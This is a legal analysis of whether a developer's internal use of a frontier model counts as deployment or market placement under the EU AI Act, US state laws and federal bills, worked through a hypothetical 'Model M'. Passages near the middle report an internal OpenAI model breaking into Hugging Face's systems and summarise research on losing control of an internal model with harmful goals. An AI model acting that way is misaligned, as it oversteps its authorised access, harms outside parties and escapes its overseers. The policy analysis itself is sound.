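Paragraph 53 of the guidelines gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Eight involve outsiders getting the model or a product built on it, for instance through an API, a download or a mobile app. The ninth is using a model for internal processes that are "essential" to a product or service the developer provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

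Under the recital, a developer that meets both conditions is exempt from the duties. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat a developer that fails either condition as having placed its model on the market. This does not follow from the recital, because a developer that fails both conditions might still have no duties if it has not supplied the model to anyone.

The Commission can reply that an exemption for harmless internal uses would be pointless if internal use could never trigger the duties, so the drafters must have thought that some internal uses would. But "in any case" can also suggest that the drafters were only giving reassurance about something they thought was already clear. The Commission's argument is the better account of what the drafters assumed, but they did not write that assumption into Article 3.

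The guidelines also differ from the recital in two details. The Commission dropped "purely" before "internal processes" and added that only the rights of people "in the Union" count, which makes sense for an EU law.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, while assessing each case individually. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has already started to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that rejects the ninth example may be right about the law, but it might have to prove that in court after the Commission has fined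 it.

### A broad reading of "commercial activity"

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, gives the fullest argument for covering internal models. Apollo Research published an earlier version in 2025 as *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo examines two ways a developer could place a model on the market without giving any outsider access. He treats the question as open and sets out objections to his own arguments.

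One approach is to read Article 3(10) broadly. Pistillo notes that several other EU laws define making available as supply, and infers that "supply" in the AI Act can mean little more than making something available. He also looks elsewhere in EU law for the meaning of "commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, describes it as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation also includes use in the trader's own business. If those meanings apply to the AI Act, a laboratory that gives its Dublin engineers a model for their work is supplying it for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo cites the Commission's ninth example in support.

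Pistillo acknowledges that this strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". Few people would say a company had put something on the market if it had only given it to its own employees. The definitions also support this objection, since Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", whereas Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union". An engineer in Dublin uses the model in the Union, but not obviously on a market.

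The broad reading would also leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act defines separately. A company that puts a system into service for its own business would almost always be placing it on the market too. The second term would add only own use unrelated to business, which is rare for a laboratory. The broad reading would also make it hard to explain why Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. Pistillo accepts that these problems might lead a court to reject the reading.

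The deforestation regulation is weaker support than it first appears. Its drafters wrote a definition that covers use in the trader's own business, which suggests that they did not expect readers to find that meaning in the ordinary words, and the AI Act has no such definition.

### What the Blue Guide adds

The AI Act's market terms come from EU product law, where they also apply to toys, lifts and medical devices. The Commission therefore says in its guidelines that the nine examples should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, whose current edition dates from 2022. Neither the guidelines nor the Blue Guide is binding.

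The Blue Guide's treatment of own use counts against the broad reading. According to the guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. A manufacturer that makes a product for its own use does not normally place it on the market. The guide adds that some EU laws cover own use anyway. Article 3(11) of the AI Act does so for systems, but the Act has no equivalent provision for models, which suggests that the normal rule applies to them.

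This puts the ninth example in tension with the handbook that the Commission tells readers to use when interpreting it. The Commission could answer that recital 97 is specific to AI models and should prevail over general guidance on products. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the ninth example depend entirely on the recital.

Under the guide, goods in a manufacturer's stock are not yet on the market, so a developer does not place Model M on the market merely by storing a copy of its weights on its own server in Frankfurt. A manufacturer can also hand over a pre-production unit for testing without placing it on the market, as long as manufacture is unfinished. The comparison with prototypes is weaker for AI models because it is hard to say when their "manufacture" ends. Developers often continue training a model after release, and the Commission treats development and market availability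 as parts of one lifecycle.

Under the Blue Guide, an offer or agreement to transfer a finished product can be enough to place it on the market, even before physical delivery. If the developer of Model M signs a contract with a French company in February for access from 1 March, it has arguably placed the model on the Union market in February. Under California law, it would not deploy the model until the customer had a working login, so the European duties could begin first.

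### The integration route

Pistillo finds his other argument more persuasive. It starts from the observation that staff rarely use a bare model. To get useful work from Model M, the developer has to run it on hardware, give it an interface, and usually connect it to files, tools or the company's code. By then M is part of an AI system.

The legal argument that a developer's own use brings its model under the Act has three steps. First, the developer builds its own model into its own system. Second, it puts that system into service by giving it to staff for own use in the Union, which Article 3(11) expressly covers. Third, recital 97 provides that when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market". Only a model that staff use outside any such system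 would fall outside the Act, and Pistillo expects few of those.

The last step is the weak one because it depends on a recital. In the 1989 *Casa Fleischhandels* case, which Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. A recital also cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on that limit elsewhere in the chapter to reject a wide reading of recital 109, because it would override the narrower research exemption in Article 2(6). An opponent could make the same objection here, since Article 2(1)(a) leaves out putting models into service and the integration sentence would in effect add it.

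A defender of the integration route can reply that the recital only helps to interpret "supply", which the Act leaves undefined. This reply is strong when the developer sells its system, because a customer who buys a chatbot receives the use of the model inside it, and the recital confirms what Article 3(9) already covers. It is weaker when the developer keeps the system, because no one outside the company has received anything.

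Pistillo also argues that leaving internal models out would distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on a powerful general-purpose model. But nothing in Article 2(1)(a) requires excluding a system just because its model is excluded, so the second system could remain covered. The gap would still matter, since the systemic-risk duties attach to the model, but it is smaller than Pistillo suggests.

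The Commission endorses the integration rule in paragraph 56 of its guidelines, as a case of market placement beyond its nine examples. It does not reconcile the rule with those examples. If every internal system in service puts its model on the market, the ninth example is nearly redundant, because a model that staff use for an essential process will usually be inside such a system.

The recital is more coherent if its sentences apply in order. First, a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. The internal-process clause then removes the duties if the process is not essential and affects nobody's rights. The sentence on systemic risk restores them for the largest models. For a model below 10^25 operations, this reading gives roughly the same result as the Commission's ninth example. The developer of a frontier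 model would have the full duties as soon as staff in the Union started using it through an internal system, even for trivial work.

This sequence is probably the best reading of recital 97 as a whole, but a recital carries less legal weight than an article. On the articles alone, the better view is that a developer does not place a model on the market by using it itself. When planning compliance, a developer should still assume that the Commission will take the wider view, at least where the model supports a service to customers or affects people in the Union.

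### Changes and commentary since the guidelines

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). One addition was Article 4a on detecting bias, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the first chapter of the amended Act. The amendments do not appear to have settled whether the Act covers internal models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the online journal Lawfare that September, Andrš (2026) linked to the amended text and still treated the question as one that needed answering. She concluded that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise.

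Andrš began with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The case shows why the Act's scope matters, since a model with no outside users harmed an outside company.

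An incident like this also makes it unclear whether a developer has met recital 97's condition about rights, if staff were running an internal test that should have affected no one and the model then broke into a system holding personal data. A test based on intended use would let the developer keep the clause's protection after causing real harm, while one based on the outcome would mean, on the Commission's approach, that a developer could place a model on the market by accident. Developers can apply the intended-use test in advance, though a court would probably also count harm that the developer should have foreseen.

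The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as technology and markets change. In May 2026 Pistillo still cited the 2025 version as C(2025) 7719, whereas the July 2025 draft was C(2025) 5045. Paragraph numbers may differ between the two, so citing section 3.1.2, which contains the nine examples, is safer than citing paragraph 53. Quotations of Articles 2 or 3 in a filing should come from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, because those in Pistillo's chapter predate the Omnibus.

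### Model M in San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose in January 2027 the developer has no plan to offer Model M in Europe, and only staff in San Francisco use it, to write internal code and memos. The developer has supplied neither the model nor any system in the Union. It has not placed Model M on the Union market under the articles, the guidelines or either of Pistillo's arguments.

This could change if the staff use Model M to check every transaction for a payment service that the developer sells in Europe. The process is then essential to a service for third parties, and the Commission's ninth example does not require the process to take place in the Union. The Commission could argue that the developer has brought the model to the Union market through the service. The argument is weaker than for a process in Dublin, because the example still has to fit a definition that requires supply on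 the Union market.

Article 2(1)(c) of the Act separately covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign laboratory that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Sharing them could bring the system under the Act, but the provision does not mention general-purpose models.

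Now the developer gives its Dublin staff access to Model M through an internal assistant. The same company employs both groups, so no subsidiary is involved. On a natural reading of Article 3(11), the developer has put the assistant into service for own use in the Union, so the assistant is covered as a system. Whether the developer has also placed Model M on the market depends on the source and on what the staff do. The table compares the results.

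| Use of Model M | On the market, by the articles alone? | On the market, by the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco staff write internal code and memos | No | No |
| San Francisco staff run checks that a European service depends on | No | Arguably, under the ninth example |
| Dublin staff write internal memos with the assistant | Probably not | Unclear: outside the ninth example, but within the integration rule |
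| Dublin staff rank Irish job applicants | Probably not | Yes, because it affects people's rights |
| European customers use the model | Yes | Yes |

The memos are the hardest case. They are not essential to any service, and if they contain no personal data they affect nobody's rights, so the internal-process clause seems to apply. But Model M exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, so under the sequential reading of recital 97 it loses the clause's protection.

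If Dublin's use counts, the developer needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a systemic-risk assessment in January. If it is established only outside the Union, it also needs a representative in the Union before any Dublin engineer uses the model. It must also publish a summary of the model's training data, which could reveal Model M's existence to the public while California still requires no public report on it.

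If the developer plans to sell Model M in Europe from 1 March, as in the original example, the location of its staff matters less. The Commission would already have expected the developer to notify it of the model, probably before training began, and to assess the model's risks during development. Giving Dublin access in January would at most make the remaining paperwork due about two months earlier. If the developer never means to release the model, giving Dublin access could be the only thing that brings it under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The cautious course is to let the Dublin office use an older model that is already on the market.

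## Proposed laws that count use itself as deployment

Under the three state laws, the developer of Model M can use the model internally for months without that use counting as deployment. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills under which a developer's own use of a frontier model would have triggered the main duties. Both states later adopted the third-party test, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 copies that test.

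### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024. It would have required developers to meet a group of duties before they used a model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance, or before they made it available for commercial or public use, whichever came first. The bill did not define "deploy".

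By that deadline, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make harm traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the use. The developer also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the first such use.

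"Exclusively" is much stricter than "primary", the word in the enacted laws. If engineers used a model mainly to find its faults but also to write code for an unrelated product, evaluation would be their primary purpose but not their exclusive one, so SB 1047 would have applied from the first day.

The bill covered internal use less consistently in the duties that came afterwards. The developer had to keep its test records for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years, which set no clear period for a model that never left the laboratory. The developer also had to repeat its compliance statement every year, but only while the model was in, or available for, commercial or public use. The bill left open whether a company's use of its own model in its business counted as "commercial use".

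Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. His veto message objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that California had rejected a trigger based on use.

### New York's definition of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), numbered S6953-B, more directly defined deploying as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to third parties. It made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating it "or other frontier models", and complying with the law. Under this definition, a company deployed a frontier model if its staff used it for any other purpose.

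Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, and put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the maximum New York can now seek for a repeat violation.

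Governor Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, according to the online encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the amendment of 27 March 2026 replaced its definition with the third-party test. No developer has had to apply the 2025 definition in practice, but a lawyer could argue that New York had a use-based definition in force for eight days. S6953-B was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026 if counted from Hochul's signature.

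The change also helps to interpret the current law. Courts often infer that a legislature which removes words from a statute means to change its effect, so a New York regulator would struggle to argue that "deploy" still covers a developer's own use. The amendment also dropped "or other frontier models" from the exception for evaluation. In New York, this supports the literal reading of the exception, under which giving a third party Model M for work on a different model counts as deployment. Neither inference is very strong, though, because the state replaced almost the whole article with California's wording at once, and legislators may never have considered either deletion separately.

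Comparing the definitions alone would be misleading because they trigger different duties. Under both earlier bills, use triggered safety measures, including a ban on unreasonably risky models, whereas deployment under the enacted laws mainly triggers a duty to publish a report. If New York had kept its 2025 definition alongside its current duties, a developer would have to publish a transparency report before its staff could start routine work with a new model.

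### Proposals in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law. Obernolte's office described it in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) as a text for public comment before formal introduction. Its prospects were uncertain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

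According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office, a large developer's published framework would have to cover "both internal and external deployment decisions". This uses "deployment" as engineers do, to include releasing a model to a company's own staff. The summary's list of key terms defined in the draft does not include "deploy", although the list may be incomplete.

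The sponsors then put the frontier provisions into a separate bill. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), H.R. 9925 was introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does define "deploy", as making a frontier model available "in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party" for the same four purposes as in the state laws. The exception covers access given mainly to develop or evaluate "such model", which leaves even less room than "the frontier model" for arguing that work on a successor is exempt.

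A developer's own use is not deployment under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill regulates internal use separately and in more detail than the state laws do. A large developer's published framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use each model internally at all, whereas the state laws mention only extensive internal use. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of its internal-use risk assessment every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The very largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their risk controls are adequate, including for internal use, with a report at least every six months.

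Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no one outside the company had ever used it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and the Secretary could renew it, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation.

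The bill misuses its own term once, in the provision on quarterly summaries. That provision refers to "internally deployed models", although under the bill's definition a model cannot be deployed internally. A court would probably read the phrase as a loose synonym for internal use, since the definition is clear and the same sentence already mentions internal use.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a different kind of bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would make deployment of the most advanced systems conditional on a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its effect on internal models would depend on its definition of deployment, which may differ from the House bill's. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

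### Which state duties would survive a federal law

Lori Trahan's office said the June draft would pre-empt, or override, state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. According to DLA Piper, the draft defines development as acts that a developer performs or directs "prior to its deployment". How much the states could still regulate would therefore depend on the meaning of deployment.

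Suppose the June draft had become law, and California wanted its periodic summary of the risks from staff using Model M in January. If "deployment" means access by a third party, the developer has not yet deployed Model M, so everything its staff do with the model counts as development, and federal law would block the summary. If "deployment" includes the developer's own use, development ended when staff began routine work with the model, and California could still require the summary. The narrow definition would thus have removed most of the states' authority over internal use, and a developer could have extended the federal protection by withholding its model from third parties.

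According to the sponsors' summary, however, the draft would also spare laws regulating "AI use or deployment". California could argue that this exception covers duties about internal use. A developer would answer that it covers only use by customers and other businesses, since otherwise internal use would count both as development, which states could not regulate, and as use, which they could. California's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "use", but a court might prefer the developer's because it gives effect to both provisions.

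The requirement to publish a transparency report would have a better chance of surviving pre-emption. It applies only to developers that deploy a model, which suggests that it regulates deployment. A developer could still argue that it regulates development, because much of the report describes tests done during development. DLA Piper was more cautious and warned that the draft could pre-empt all three state frontier laws.

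The FRONTIER Act drops this approach. The U.S. House of Representatives text bars any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The bar applies whether or not the developer has deployed the model, and the bill's definition of a developer expressly includes a company that builds models for its own use. State transparency reports, incident reports and Illinois's annual audit fall within these areas. California's whistleblower protection does not, because none of the areas concerns how a company treats its employees.

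The bill would probably also block the states' internal-use summaries in their present form, though this is less clear. One part of the transparency area covers a developer's policies for managing risks from "development, training, evaluation, or release", a list that leaves out use. But another part covers the results of any testing for catastrophic risk, which a useful summary would normally contain. A state might keep a narrower duty, such as reporting how many employees can use an unreleased model.

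The word "new" is also uncertain. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026. The developer would answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The developer has the better argument, because the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and states normally enforce laws they already have. The FRONTIER Act would limit the loss to the states by imposing similar federal duties and letting a state attorney general opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries.

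### Reasons to regulate from first use

A model can cause harm before any outsider has access to it, and a legal duty that begins only with the first customer would come too late to prevent that harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, focuses on two such dangers. In one, a company uses a model with harmful goals in its AI research and loses control of it. In the other, a company gains great power from its internal models without anyone outside noticing.

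The Hugging Face attack, which involved an internal OpenAI model, is the best real example so far. It is weaker evidence for the definitions that California and New York tried, because both made exceptions for evaluating a model. If OpenAI was testing the model at the time, that use would not have triggered either bill, although the incident would still have been reportable.

Kwon and Casper, in their 2026 paper on internal deployment, identified three gaps in current regulation. The scope of the rules is unclear, companies assess a model at one moment although internal systems keep changing, and regulators know far less than the companies do. Counting use itself as deployment makes the scope clearer. SB 1047 would also have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, which would have helped account for changes after the first assessment. Under any definition of deployment,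 regulators would still know far less than companies unless the law also required developers to send them useful information.

A use-based trigger would also make the undefined term "third party" much less important, because if a company's own routine use counts, it rarely matters whether its subsidiary or contractor is an outsider. But the developer would still have to distinguish routine work from training and evaluation, which is hard when the same engineers use the same model for both on the same day.

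A law could instead begin the duties when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, whoever is using it. If tests showed that Model M could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the duties would apply even if only ten engineers had access. Otherwise, the whole company could use it without triggering them. This test matches the danger more closely than use or deployment does. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duties apply, and at present that is usually the developer, which has an interest in a low result. The state laws already use capability thresholds inside the published frameworks, but each developer sets its own.

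### Reasons to wait for a third party

The first argument for the enacted test is certainty. A company can usually name the day it first gave a customer a login and prove it with records. First internal use has no such clear date, because staff start using a model before its training is finished. This advantage holds for an ordinary product launch but shrinks when it is unclear who counts as a third party.

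A trigger based on use could also expose research and trade secrets. If a company had to publish a report when it first used a model internally, competitors and anyone thinking of stealing the weights would learn about the model months before the company had a product to sell. This is a good reason not to require publication at that stage, but a law could still require a confidential filing like California's internal-use summaries.

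Counting internal use as deployment would also increase the burden on laboratories, which train many versions that they later abandon. Under SB 1047 or the 2025 New York text, each version above the threshold could have needed its own test records and safeguards before anyone used it for ordinary work, even if it never reached the public.

The best argument for the third-party test is that the enacted laws have separate duties for internal use, so "deploy" does not have to cover it. Those duties are weak, however, because they depend on the developer's own framework. Legislators could strengthen them by requiring an assessment before staff begin routine work with a frontier model and having the developer file it confidentially. That would keep the useful part of SB 1047 while avoiding early publication, and it seems a better remedy than calling internal use "deployment".

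### Staff use Model M to draft emails

In the table's hypothetical case, some of the developer's staff use Model M in January, before any outsider has access, to draft an email to an office supplier. At least one of these employees works in New York. The model cost more than $100 million to train, which is a condition in both of the earlier state bills.

| Law or bill | Does drafting the email trigger deployment duties? | Main consequence for the developer | Status |
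|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, though the bill did not call it deployment | Assessment, test records and safeguards before the first email; statement to the Attorney General within 30 days | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, text of June 2025 | Yes | Published safety protocol, test records and safeguards before the first email | Replaced in March 2026 |
| Enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | Separate duties on internal use, such as periodic summaries | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois, with some Illinois duties from 2028 |
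| House discussion draft (June 2026) | Unclear | A framework covering internal deployment decisions | Released for comment |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No | A framework covering the decision to use the model internally; quarterly summaries | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |

Under the two use-based texts, whether drafting an email with Model M counts as deployment could depend on what the email is about. If an engineer asks Model M to draft a message about a fault in its own training run, the use is arguably part of training the model and therefore exempt, but using it to draft an order for printer paper is not. No company could sort its emails this way, so in practice a developer would have treated the day it gave staff general access as the date of deployment.

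The developer might instead claim that it gave Model M to staff to test how well it writes emails. This argument would fail under SB 1047 because the staff also needed the emails, so evaluation was not the exclusive purpose. The exception in the New York State Senate text included neither "exclusively" nor "primary", so the argument would have had a better chance there.

An assessment of catastrophic risk looks excessive when staff are only using Model M to write an email ordering printer paper. A supporter of the use-based test would reply that the assessment concerns the model, and that staff who have it for email could use it for something much riskier an hour later. This is a fair answer if staff have general access to the model, but it is less convincing if the developer has restricted the model to a tool that can only suggest wording.

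The risk also changes if Model M can send emails itself, because it could then contact people outside the company without an employee reading the message first. Neither the two earlier state bills nor the enacted definition distinguishes drafting an email from sending one.

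## Employees and corporate affiliates

In January, when only the developer's own employees can use Model M, the developer has not deployed it under any of the three state laws. A company acts through its people, so employees' use of a model at work is the company's own use. This is true whether the users are ten engineers or 40,000 staff, and whether they use Model M to write code, screen job applicants or trade shares with the company's money. The number of users matters only for the framework, which must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

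Every employee is legally a separate person from the developer, and the Illinois General Assembly listed "the large frontier developer, its employees, and its contractors" as three items in its audit rules. But if employees were third parties, almost any internal use would be deployment, and the provisions on internal use would cover almost nothing. Employees are insiders because they work for the developer and under its direction. Being a separate legal person therefore cannot be enough to make someone a third party, which matters when the recipient is a company.

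Employees stop being insiders when they leave the company. If the developer lets departing staff keep their Model M accounts as a perk, it has made the model available to third parties, and even one retired engineer's account could trigger the transparency report. But if an employee lends a friend a login, the developer has not given the friend access unless it knows about the sharing and allows it.

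### Employees in Europe

Whether the EU AI Act covers a model can depend on where employees work and what their work supports. In the Commission's view, work by staff in Dublin can therefore bring Model M under the Act even though the same work in San Francisco would not.

The Act also covers deployers "located within the Union", under Article 2(1)(b). Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in Europe could be deployers if they use a coding agent that the company built overseas and gave to staff worldwide. That seems unlikely for an individual engineer, because a deployer uses a system "under its authority" and an engineer normally uses a work tool under the employer's authority. The company is the more natural deployer. In either case, the provision applies only to systems, so being covered by it does not mean that the developer has placed Model M on the market.

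Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads "sole" as ruling out a model with several uses. On this reading, the exemption would not help a Dublin team that only studies how Model M stores facts if the marketing department uses the same model to write advertisements.

### Whether an affiliate is a third party

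Large corporate groups often put their laboratory, product business and foreign offices in separate companies. California law defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. However, it uses the term to add up revenue, not to define "deploy".

On one reading, a separately incorporated affiliate is a third party because it is another legal person. California's definition calls an affiliate "a person". The law also defines a large developer as one whose revenue exceeds the threshold "together with its affiliates". Those words would be unnecessary if "frontier developer" already meant the whole group.

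This reading also avoids a gap in the duty to publish. Only a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, owes a transparency report. Suppose a laboratory trains a model and transfers it to a sister company, which sells access to the public. The sister company has trained nothing, so it owes no report. If the transfer was not deployment, the laboratory could claim that it had deployed nothing, and if that claim succeeded, nobody would have to report on a publicly available model. A court could also close the gap by holding that the laboratory makes its model available to the public through its sister company.

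The opposite reading treats the group as one developer. The revenue test offers weak support for this. It treats the group as a single economic unit, which prevents a company from escaping the heavier duties by splitting itself up, but a rule about size need not determine who counts as a recipient. The act's other uses of "third party" give this reading more support, because courts usually assume that a term keeps the same meaning throughout a statute. If a wholly owned subsidiary were a third party, a laboratory could have its subsidiary test Model M and call this third-party evaluation in its transparency report, which would defeat the purpose of the disclosure.

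Treating every affiliate as a third party would also make the legal result depend on which company in a corporate group employs a worker. American companies commonly employ foreign staff through local subsidiaries. If an Irish subsidiary employed the Dublin engineers, the developer would deploy Model M under California law by giving them logins for ordinary work, while engineers in San Francisco with the same jobs and managers would still be insiders.

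The text favours the separate-person reading, mainly because the words "together with its affiliates" are hard to explain otherwise. But the reason for treating employees as insiders also applies to some of a subsidiary's staff. If an engineer in Dublin takes instructions from San Francisco and works on the developer's own projects, a court could fairly treat her use as the developer's, whichever company pays her. A subsidiary with its own managers, customers and business is different, because it receives the model for its own purposes. This compromise would also stop a laboratory from passing off an in-house testing subsidiary as a third-party evaluator. But the act doesn't state this compromise, so a cautious developer would publish its report before such a subsidiary gets access.

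A developer should also treat a subsidiary the same way throughout its filings, because inconsistent treatment would be hard to defend. If it publishes no report because it considers the subsidiary part of itself, then the subsidiary's use of Model M is internal use, and any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk belongs in the confidential summaries.

### New York, Illinois and the legislative history

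New York and Illinois leave the same question open. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* described the Illinois threshold definitions, which count affiliates' revenue, as "materially identical" to those in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* said Illinois modelled its act "in significant part" on the other two states' laws. But New York and Illinois both included some wording that California's law lacks.

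The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* ends its definition of "person" with a "group of persons acting in concert", and Illinois uses the same words. A developer could therefore argue that its corporate group is one person, and that no member is a third party to the others. This argument is reasonably strong for affiliates that trained the model together, because they plausibly form a single frontier developer, but weaker for an affiliate that only receives the finished model. If every corporate group were one person, there would also be little point in defining an affiliate as a person that controls another person.

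Other provisions slightly favor treating affiliates as separate. In both states a large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever the model changes owner, and neither law exempts a transfer to a parent or sister company. The statement must also name the holders of 5% or more of a private developer, or of 50% or more of a publicly traded one, but these rules do not establish which of those owners is a third party.

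Illinois also calls its independent auditor a "third party" and bars the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If "third party" already excluded affiliates, part of that ban would be unnecessary, but the ban would still have an effect because it also covers small shareholdings.

The legislative history only slightly supports the reading that treats a corporate group as one developer. The California Assembly committee referred to "released" models, and few people would say that a company had released a model by giving it to its own subsidiary, but the statute's test is "deploy". Neither state's text nor the committee's description settles which of the two readings is correct.

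### Transfers within a group under EU law

Under the EU definitions of making available and placing on the market, the test for group companies is whether one supplies a model to another on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. The definitions do not use the term "third party". The Blue Guide requires an agreement between two parties. A licence from the San Francisco developer to an Irish subsidiary meets that requirement, but a login for the developer's own employee does not.

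The AI Act's definitions also refer to legal persons, not groups. EU competition law usually treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one "undertaking", but the Act does not use that concept to define a provider.

The main objection is that a parent that gives a model only to its subsidiary has offered it to nobody else, so it is odd to describe the model as on a market. Commentators also sometimes use "internal" to cover a whole corporate group. Pistillo's example of an internally deployed model is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as used by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, separate businesses owned by Alphabet. This is only slight evidence, since AlphaFold is not a general-purpose model and Pistillo was making a different point.

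A transfer to an Irish subsidiary with its own business is probably a supply on the Union market, based on the articles alone. The argument is weaker if the subsidiary only employs staff who work for the parent. The difference between these cases hardly matters for an internal assistant built on Model M, because Article 3(11) covers both supply to another deployer and the provider's own use.

The internal-process clause in recital 97 protects a corporate group less than it protects a single company. It covers a developer's use of "an own model", and the Irish subsidiary did not develop Model M. The clause also does not apply if the process is essential to a service for "third parties", another term the Act leaves undefined. If a subsidiary counts as a third party, a developer would lose the clause's protection when it runs Model M on its own servers for a process essential to a service for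 that subsidiary, even if nobody outside the group uses the service.

### Model M inside and outside the group

In each version below, the developer gives Model M to one other business in January, and that business's staff use it for their ordinary work. In the European column, these staff are assumed to be in Dublin.

| Who receives Model M | Deployed under the state laws? | On the market under the EU articles? |
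|---|---|---|
| A product division of the same company | No | Probably not, though the Commission may disagree depending on the work |
| A wholly owned subsidiary with its own business | Probably, but unsettled | Probably |
| A minority investor without control | Yes | Yes |

**A product division** is part of the same legal person as the developer, so its use is internal even if it only sells software, as long as customers receive only the model's output. In the EU, the Commission could still treat Model M as on the market if the division's work is essential to a service for others.

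Google DeepMind shows how hard it can be to tell a division from an affiliate. Google bought DeepMind, then a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. The legal answer would depend on which companies trained a given model and which company employs the people using it. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, which made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. If a laboratory gave a separate group company access to an unreleased frontier model for similar work on its data centres, that would be deployment under the separate-person reading. If the two companies had trained the model together, the New York and Illinois wording on persons acting in concert would support the opposite answer.

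**A wholly owned subsidiary** is the hardest of the three cases, whether the subsidiary uses its parent's model or the parent uses the subsidiary's. SpaceX, for example, bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. If SpaceX's rocket engineers use an unreleased Grok model, that use could count as internal or external depending on whether xAI is still a separate company. If SpaceX has absorbed xAI, the engineers and the model's developers have the same employer, and the use is internal. A group could therefore settle the question by merging two of its companies, without changing who uses the model or how.

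The two companies may already have been affiliates before the purchase. Elon Musk led both at the time, and the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" include individuals. If he controlled both, they were under common control, and either company's revenue would have counted towards the other's total.

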